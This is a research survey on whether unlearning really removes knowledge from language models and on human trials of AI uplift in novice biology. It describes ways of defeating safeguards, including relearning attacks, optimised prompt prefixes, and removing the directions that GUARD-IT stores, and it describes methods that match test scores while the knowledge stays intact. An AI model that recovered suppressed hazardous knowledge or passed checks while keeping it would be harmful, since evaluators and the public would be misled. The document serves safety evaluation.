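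The average scores on the forgotten works bear more directly on that question. For style and content, the unlearned models averaged between 0.23 and 0.31, while the original model averaged about 0.2 in English and between 0.04 and 0.08 in Dutch. The unlearned English model may therefore have come within 0.1 of the original, but the Dutch one probably didn't. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the original model received different prompts. A model fine-tuned only on the retained works would be a proper reference.

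### Why one unlearning recipe can't work for every model

Yu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that an unlearning method validated on a small model, where a reference is available, can be trusted on larger models. They study "local" methods, which calculate their changes from the forget set alone. These methods are popular because they need little computation, but their results depend on the order in which the model learned its training data, which the methods don't take into account.

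Their proof concerns linear regression with more adjustable weights than data points, so many settings of the weights fit the data. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and each stage of training keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. The models end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same material by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the weights to increase the model's errors on that material.

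Gradient ascent pushes harder on a model whose errors are already larger, so any difference between the two models on the forget set grows. If Δ is the difference between their weights and X is the matrix of inputs in the forget set, which has k examples, then after t steps of size η:

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)^t Δ_0

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves Δ unchanged. The other term magnifies the part of Δ that affects predictions on the forget set. If each step widens the gap by 5%, 100 steps widen it about 130-fold.

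Yu and colleagues call a model "retrain equivalent" if the average squared difference between its predictions and those of a reference model is within some tolerance. If two models both met that standard, the average squared difference between their predictions could be at most four times the tolerance. The difference between the models grows exponentially, so it eventually exceeds that limit, and at least one model must then fail the standard. Giving each model its own reference, retrained in the matching order, would only delay this, because the distance between two fixed references doesn't grow.

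The proof doesn't show that unlearning always fails. One of the two models might match the reference, and a developer might stop before the models diverge too much. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use the retain data, change the original training or come with a formal guarantee. No one has extended it to large language models.

In experiments on language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in four different orders, then had each model unlearn the dataset that had taught it to refuse unsafe requests. The models diverged within a few steps. The effect on accuracy in a school mathematics test varied by over 20% depending on the training order.

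Models usually forgot material most slowly when they had learned it last. In the smallest Llama model, one round of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the refusal training had come first, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. An equivalence result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another with a different training history, even if the developer used the same unlearning method on both.

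### When the reference itself varies

Two valid references can also differ from each other. Selvas-Sala and colleagues compared their Clean model with an independent CLIP model trained on another dataset, which also didn't include the fictional people. The Clean model matched faces with names correctly 1.1% of the time and the independent one 0.5%. This difference has no practical importance, but with roughly 15,000 pictures it is highly statistically significant. Under SALMUBench's own statistical rule, a model that was never trained on the data would therefore fail to count as unlearned.

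More sensitive tests make this worse. A kernel two-sample test, for instance, can detect almost any kind of difference between two sets of outputs. It uses a function k that measures how similar two outputs are. If x and x′ are outputs from one model, and y and y′ are outputs from the other, the distance between the models is:

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

This quantity is zero if outputs from different models are as similar as outputs from the same model. With a suitable k, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Two training runs almost never produce identical distributions, so with enough data the test will flag a correctly retrained model as different from the reference.

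A three-sample test avoids this by adding outputs from the original model as it was before unlearning. It tests whether the unlearned model is closer to the reference than to the original. On SALMUBench's similarity measure, the independent model scores 0.149, which is 0.007 from the Clean model's score and 0.173 from the Compromised model's, so it would easily pass.

But an unlearned model can pass a three-sample test while keeping much of what it should have lost. Descent to Delete, one of the nine methods, reduced the similarity score from 0.322 to 0.227, which removed only 53% of the difference from the Clean model's 0.142. With 30,000 pairs, a three-sample test could probably still confirm that the unlearned model is closer to the Clean model than to its starting point. Such a result shows that unlearning got the model more than halfway to the Clean model, which is much weaker than equivalence.

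Evaluators could do better by training several references and measuring how much they differ. An equivalence test could then show whether the unlearned model is about as close to the references as they are to each other. It would not show whether the model is safe, and neither would any other test with a margin based on random variation. Selvas-Sala and colleagues have only two never-trained models, which give a rough idea of this variation. On the similarity measure, the closest of the nine methods produces a model 0.066 from the Clean model, more than nine times the distance between the two never-trained models.

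### Matching scores with the knowledge intact

With GUARD-IT, a model can match a reference on a test without losing any knowledge, because the method doesn't change the model's weights. When a question resembles the forget set, GUARD-IT redirects the model's internal activity away from that material. It doesn't intervene on other questions.

Turani and colleagues also tried this on dangerous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks from the WMDP benchmark. The model's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, where guessing would give 25%. They had no model that had never been trained on the material, but evaluators can compare the score with guessing. With about 2,000 questions, the 90% interval for the model's final accuracy runs from 24.8% to 28.1%, so it is equivalent to guessing within a margin of 5 points.

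Yet the model still contains all of the knowledge. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has the weights, or who removes the stored directions that GUARD-IT uses, gets the original model back. They intend the method for models that people can use only through a company's servers.

A different test can reveal the change even from outside the model. Turani and colleagues ran five attacks for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. Before unlearning, the attacks separated forgotten examples from unseen ones almost perfectly. With GUARD-IT switched on, four of them picked out the forgotten example only about 25% of the time when given one of each, compared with 50% by chance. The model now assigned lower probability to the forgotten material than to text it had never seen, so an attacker who knows this can reverse the guesses and be right about 75% of the time.

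## Does slow relearning show that knowledge has been removed?

Slow relearning alone doesn't show that knowledge is gone, because a developer can make a model slow to relearn without removing anything. It is much better evidence if a model that never had the knowledge learns it just as slowly, but the conclusion still holds only up to the amount of training the evaluators tried.

In a relearning test, evaluators further train a model that has undergone unlearning and track its score on the subject it was meant to forget. Restoring access to knowledge that is still in the model should take little training, whereas lost knowledge has to be learned again. Fast recovery suggests that unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

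### How fast unlearned models recover

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) did much to make this test standard. It studied RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes dangerous material. Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% afterwards, where guessing gives 25%. Training the unlearned model on five samples from the forget set raised its score to 62.4%. Training it instead on ten samples from the retain set, which excludes the dangerous material, raised its score to 61.6%.

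The recovered models answered about 400 more questions correctly than the unlearned one, and ten samples on other subjects could hardly have supplied those answers. Łucki and colleagues also restored the score to 64.7% without further training, by removing certain patterns from the model's internal activity. A copy of the model trained to refuse such questions scored 27.9% at first and 57.3% after training on five forget-set samples, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training.

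*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) had already found that training on public articles could bring back hazardous knowledge. One unlearned model's average score for answer quality, as graded by a language model, rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

If evaluators train a model on the facts it was supposed to forget, they can't tell whether it remembered them or learned them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by splitting the facts. They chose facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of historical events, made a model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths, and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the retraining shouldn't have helped with the remaining facts.

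For facts learned in pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text), the retrained unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a model that only guessed would reach 38% of that accuracy. A model that reached 88% of it would score about 57% and have 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

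Two of the three methods were much more robust on random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, with recovery below 35%. Benchmarks that use invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, although Deeb and Roger tested only one set of invented facts.

Some newer methods do far better on the same kind of test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that most methods mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Their method targets the weaker patterns instead. After retraining, an RMU model's score on dangerous biology rose from 26.7% to 49.8%, while the score for the best version of the new method in their main comparison rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. The original model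 scored 64.0%, and general knowledge was almost unaffected.

This is progress, but it depends on the settings. When Xiao and colleagues excluded two instead of eight of the strongest patterns from unlearning, the score after retraining was 36.7%. A score near 26% is also informative only if the test is large. With 157 held-out questions, the number Deeb and Roger used, the 90% interval would run from about 21% to 32%. Other recent methods remain easy to undo. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery after training on a few related samples.

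### Can the test teach what it is looking for?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that a relearning test may teach a model new knowledge, which is then mistaken for knowledge it already had. They tested this on Phi-1.5 with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about these people. Yet training it on some of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on others. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option.

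In their other experiments, models usually needed fewer samples to relearn when the retraining material had the same format as the unlearning material. The results also depended on how answers were scored. Retraining mostly restored the original accuracy when the model's answer was its most probable letter. Accuracy recovered less when the answer was the option whose full text was most probable, especially for one of the two unlearning methods.

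Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% by placing an optimised prefix of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before every question. A prefix of that length, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, can hold about 1,500 bits of information. Feng and colleagues estimate that it takes about 1,430 bits to store the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions, so the prefix could in principle contain them.

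The argument is stronger than this estimate suggests, because a model can get 25% right by guessing. The least information that could raise accuracy from 25% to 55% is, per question:

2 + 0.55 × log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.15 ≈ 0.29 bits

That comes to about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, a quarter of what the prefix can hold. The answers would therefore fit in the prefix, but this doesn't mean it contained them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions, which left little opportunity for answers to the others to enter it, although the procedure also used the original model, which could answer many of those questions correctly.

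To show that the concern is practical, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy to optimise a prefix. The prefix raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge, but it may instead have brought out biology knowledge already in the original model, which had never undergone unlearning. Either way, a prefix can raise a model's score by 14 points when unlearning has suppressed nothing, so a similar rise in an unlearned model doesn't prove that its knowledge was only suppressed.

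Multiple-choice questions make this problem worse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also trained models that had seen little dangerous biology on documents containing deliberately false biology, and the models' scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting such shortcuts. The longest-answer shortcut alone can't explain Łucki and colleagues' 62.4%, but it could account for all of a rise from 30% to 45%.

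A score can also rise because training repairs general damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one unlearned model regained 17 percentage points on the forgotten subject, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55% as retraining partly repaired the damage from unlearning. Three other damaged models did not recover and regained almost nothing on the subject. Their failure to relearn is not evidence that unlearning had precisely removed the target knowledge.

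Some recoveries are hard to explain as the new training text teaching the model the missing facts. *BLUR* (2025) found that scores rose even after training on text with little relevance to the forgotten subject. They also rose very slightly after training on Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text that can't teach those facts.

### Comparing two recovery curves

Deeb and Roger say the main problem with measuring relearning time is the lack of a reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 500 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that never learned the material would take. Testing such a model provides the baseline and also answers Feng and colleagues' objection. If the test teaches something, it should teach both models, so any extra recovery in the unlearned model suggests that it kept some knowledge.

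Evaluators could run the comparison as follows:

1. They fix the retraining material, the maximum number of steps, the points at which they will test the models, and a margin.
2. They train both models on the same material, trying several learning rates and keeping the one that recovers the most for each model.
3. At each point, both models answer the same questions about facts that the retraining material doesn't contain.
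4. They subtract the reference's score from the unlearned model's. If the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is below the margin at every point, the unlearned model has no meaningful head start within that amount of training.

This is a non-inferiority test at each point. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions per model and a margin of 5 percentage points:

| Training steps | Reference | Unlearned model | Difference | Upper end of 90% interval | Below 5 points? |
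|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 0 | +3.2 | Yes |
| 100 | 27% | 28% | +1 | +4.3 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 31% | 41% | +10 | +13.5 | No |
| 10,000 | 52% | 55% | +3 | +6.7 | Not shown |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 steps could report that the unlearned model relearns no faster than the reference, within a 5-point margin. By 1,000 steps this is clearly false, since the lower end of the interval is +6.5 points. Both results are accurate for the amount of training used, so a claim about relearning means little unless it states that amount.

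The gap shrinks again by 10,000 steps because the reference has had time to learn the subject. With enough training, any two working models will end up with similar scores, even if one of them had all the relevant knowledge from the start. Evaluators therefore have to compare scores throughout training.

A model that matches the reference can still be unsafe. In the example, the reference reaches 52% after 10,000 steps, so a safety claim also needs an upper bound on the unlearned model's score.

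The intervals in the table account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the evaluators do four runs per model, that variation alone gives an interval of 4.1 points either side of the average difference. With a 5-point margin, the observed difference would have to be under 0.9 points to pass.

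The comparison also assumes that the two models learn equally well. An unlearned model with general damage might relearn slowly even if it kept the knowledge. Evaluators can check for this by teaching both models an unrelated new subject. They should also include a positive control, a model known to retain the knowledge without showing it.

### What happens with a real reference

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs on both languages until their outputs were nearly identical, so a test of outputs would have suggested that it had never learned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference.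 The same thing happened with multiplication and division. An equivalence test on scores can show that two models' outputs match very closely, but even that is weak evidence that knowledge is gone.

When Lee and colleagues instead trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the reference, it relearned at about the reference's speed. Training one to imitate an unlearned model also worked well, and in some cases its relearning curve came close to the reference's, though they didn't test this closeness against an equivalence margin. The result makes sense because randomly initialized weights contain no earlier knowledge that could remain hidden after training.

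For larger models, the best references come from filtering, in which developers remove material on a subject before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from papers on dangerous biology, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

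The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times what the defences added after pretraining could withstand. The contrast was even clearer with training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking (a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful material) but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Models learn little about bioweapons from Wikipedia text, so this comparison largely avoids the objection that they learn the dangerous material during the test itself.

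The training budget was small by an attacker's standards. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' pretraining data. The experiment supports the claim that filtered models resist 34 chip-hours of retraining by the methods tried, but it doesn't show how they would hold up against someone with a hundred times as much computing power.

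Filtered models can also use information in the prompt that was filtered out of their training data. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, these models did well on questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and passages in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, so a relearning test is weak evidence of what it could do with that tool.

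Filtering can miss some of the target material, and comparing an unlearned model with a poorly filtered one makes unlearning look more effective. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical tokens, which also catches medical passages in documents about other subjects. Among their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as an RMU model to regain the unfiltered model's performance, while the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many. An evaluator who compared RMU only with the document-filtered model could conclude that it had come fairly close to removing the knowledge.

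Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the reduction was about 30 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens to reach the original model's performance on biology. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. Their own method confines biology to a set part of the model during training and then deletes that part. The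 resulting model also needed 92 million tokens, the same as the model trained without any of these four subjects.

A relearning attack can raise accuracy even in a model that never had the knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports two such attacks on image classifiers that had been retrained without one class of pictures. The classifiers' accuracy on the missing class rose from 0% to about 66% under one attack and 12% under the other. If an unlearned classifier reached 60% under the first attack, that alone would not show that unlearning had failed.

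### Slower than a model that never learned

A model can relearn a subject more slowly than one that never learned it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of those documents. This model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to perform as well on such text as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million.

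The slower model had seen more medical text than the filtered one, so less exposure to medicine can't explain its slowness. The extra training seems to have created an obstacle to learning, so relearning speed here measures something other than missing knowledge. The obstacle is useful if it makes an attacker's work harder, but 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount of text.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) demonstrates this on O'Brien and colleagues' models. The researchers rewrote the unfiltered model's weights without training it or changing its outputs. The rewritten model still had all its knowledge of dangerous biology, but it relearned more slowly than the filtered model. An evaluator who went by relearning speed alone would have concluded that the unfiltered model was the one that lacked the knowledge.

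Slow relearning is increasingly hard to interpret as evidence of removal because some developers now train models specifically to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does this for image models. When a method is designed to delay relearning, a long delay may show only that the method achieved this, and the knowledge could still be there.

Such obstacles may also fail against a different training procedure. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Evaluators should therefore try several very different training procedures and report the fastest recovery, along with the tokens and computing time each procedure used.

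## Have human trials shown that AI gives no meaningful help in biology?

No trial has shown this. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI models, but its results are also compatible with AI doubling a novice's chance of success. In a separate study, novices who answered biology questions on a computer did far better with AI than without it.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group, of 76, could use only the internet. The other 77 people could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that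 normally block dangerous requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks. Everyone received training in safety and in using AI models, but not in how to do the tasks. The materials were harmless, though the tasks required skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three tasks that formed a "core sequence". The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

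Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was 0.759. The table also gives the results for each task, with percentages from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

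| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

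The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the comparison group (p = 0.025).

### Why this is not evidence of equivalence

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, meant to show that one option is better than another. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference.

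The tasks were much harder than expected. The plan assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would complete molecular cloning and 42% would complete virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Only nine participants in the whole trial completed the core sequence. At the internet group's observed success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues estimated the trial's power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate to about 12%, and the trial would miss an effect of that size nearly two times in three.

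The p-value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better, and it is high because that group did slightly worse. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference.

To support a claim of "no meaningful help", the trial would have to pass a non-inferiority test, which tries to reject the hypothesis that AI helps by at least some margin. Hong and colleagues didn't set a margin or run this test, so the following calculation is not theirs, but it uses their published counts. It takes a doubling of the success rate as the margin and uses the score method, an approximation that suits small counts:

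1. Find the two success rates that fit the data best if one is exactly twice the other. These are 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it.
2. Subtract twice the internet group's observed rate from the AI group's observed rate. This gives 5.2 − 13.2 = −8.0 percentage points. If AI doubled the success rate, the result would be zero on average.
3. Divide by the standard error implied by the rates in step 1, which is 5.4 points. This gives −1.48.
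4. Compare this with −1.645, the cut-off for a 5% error rate. The result doesn't reach it, and the p-value is about 0.07.

The trial therefore doesn't exclude a doubling. Repeating the calculation for other ratios gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 2.2.

The test narrowly failed. It would have passed, with a p-value of about 0.03, if three people in the AI group had completed the core sequence instead of four. Active Site likewise warns that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

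A trial this small was unlikely to rule out a doubling. If AI gave no help at all and 6.6% of both groups succeeded, the trial would rule out a doubling only about a third of the time. For 80% power, it would need roughly 370 people per group, almost five times as many as took part. Raising the success rate would be much cheaper than recruiting that many people. If 30% of novices could complete the sequence, perhaps because they had more time, about 60 people per group would be enough.

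The conclusion also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. The same data give a one-sided upper limit of about 5.4 percentage points on the increase from AI, so the trial would pass with a margin of 10 points. But an increase of just under 10 points would more than double the success rate, from 6.6% to over 16%.

The trial provides good evidence against the effect its designers expected. They planned for an increase of 21.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points. Active Site's claim of "some confidence there was not a large effect" is fair if "large" means an increase of around 20 points. The paper's statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is harder to defend, because the interval allows for a doubling, which many people would consider substantial.

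### What the pooled analysis adds

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis of success and failure on all five tasks. Their hierarchical model partially pooled AI's effects across the tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill.

For the core sequence, the analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that AI helped. Hong and colleagues then used the statistical model to predict results for new participants on a new task of the same general kind. For this "typical" task, the risk ratio was 1.42, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped.

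This analysis suggests that AI probably helped a little, although the main result gives a different impression. The internet group led by one person on the core sequence, but the AI group did better on most of the other tasks.

The upper limit of 2.62 means that, if the model and its priors are right, there is a 2.5% probability that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by more than 2.62. This limit doesn't rule out a doubling. If the posterior is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, as the published intervals suggest, the probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is about 13% for a typical task and 7% for the core sequence.

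A limit for one task also does not apply to a project made up of several tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of completing each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by nearly 2.9.

The number 2.62 appears twice in the results by coincidence. One is the upper end of the confidence interval for the main result, and depends only on the nine people who completed the core sequence. The other is the upper end of the credible interval for a hypothetical new task, and depends on a model of all five tasks. The intervals estimate different quantities, so the match doesn't mean that one confirms the other.

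Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the registered analysis. They selected one of four models by checking how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice of model probably didn't matter much. The tasks are a bigger limitation. Five tasks provide little information about how much AI's effect varies from task to task, and participants couldn't attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, so an advantage in cell culture could carry over into virus production.

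Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group than in the control group. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. These results support a modest benefit, but the 21 steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A group that gets ahead at the start will therefore often stay ahead.

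### Trials that measured other things

Earlier trials mostly asked people to write plans. In 2024, the research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI published a trial the same year with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

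*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, says the early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet. That is accurate, but the trials were too small to rule out a benefit. With 25 experts in each group, even a trial that observed a difference of exactly zero could not rule out a true difference of up to almost half a standard deviation. These trials also tested models that are now far out of date.

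The main evidence that AI helps novices comes from an online study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several mid-2025 models and others used only the internet. The AI users were more accurate on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group and 22.2% for expert virologists.

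Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 for the novices with AI, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but describe them as 4.16 times more accurate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, about three and a half times as high. The difference between the two measures grows as success becomes more common. If half of the internet users' answers had been right, the same odds ratio would have meant an increase to 81%.

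The finding is still strong, because even at the lower end of the interval, accuracy would more than double, from 5% to about 12%. An evaluator using the same margin that the laboratory trial failed to rule out could therefore reject the claim that AI gives novices no meaningful help with these questions.

There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, each working sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did the programming and longer design tasks. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, although Zhang and colleagues asked them not to look at the answers. AI showed no benefit on only one set of tasks, where internet users scored 58.2% and AI users scored 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for these tasks, and they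 suspect this removed much of the advantage AI would otherwise have given, since participants no longer had to find the relevant research.

The online and laboratory results don't contradict each other, because answering a question and carrying out an experiment take different skills. A model could raise people's success rate on questions a lot but their success rate in experiments only a little. Neither study establishes how much a person with more training, more time or a better model would benefit from better answers.

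More recent trials have tested experts. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans for a difficult virology problem with its models than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. This is another sign that AI helps with written work, but it does not show how much AI helps in a laboratory.

### What forecasters expected

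Before the results of the Active Site trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

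| Median prediction for the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result is very strong evidence against the median prediction that 27% of the AI group would succeed. If that had been the true success rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people would have been about one in a million.

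But the forecasters were more clearly wrong about how hard the tasks were than about how much AI would help in relative terms. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, from 8% to 16%, and the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit, an increase of about a third.

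Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A small change seems about right. The core-sequence results are only about two and a half times as probable under the best-fitting success rates with no benefit from AI as under the best-fitting rates with AI doubling success, which is weak evidence against a doubling. Learning that novices find the work hard with or without AI is also somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters were also considering accidents, and outbreaks that people with more training might cause.

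The forecasters expected only slow change. Their median prediction was that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If 25% of an AI group instead succeeded, compared with 5% of an internet group, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

### Do the trials understate the risk?

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes for METR, an AI testing organisation, that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. If participants use the models badly, a trial can underestimate what a more practised user could do. Righetti thinks it is still unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in real use.

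Many participants appear to have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often help diagnose a problem from a photograph. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. In the online study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%.

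Hong and colleagues reply that people who used the models more did not do better, which they take as evidence against a simple link between AI use and success. Their data don't support a strong conclusion either way. In cell culture, the only task they could analyse this way, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with an odds ratio of 1.39 for success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). This interval is compatible with a large benefit from heavier use, a moderate disadvantage, or no effect. The researchers also didn't control how much each person used the models. People who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

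Another explanation for the weak result is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who also worked on the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined this explanation in a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

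They focused on a planning decision in the cloning task that requires no practical skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of the group completed the task, which suggested that practical work was the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. According to the reanalysis, only 29 people used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

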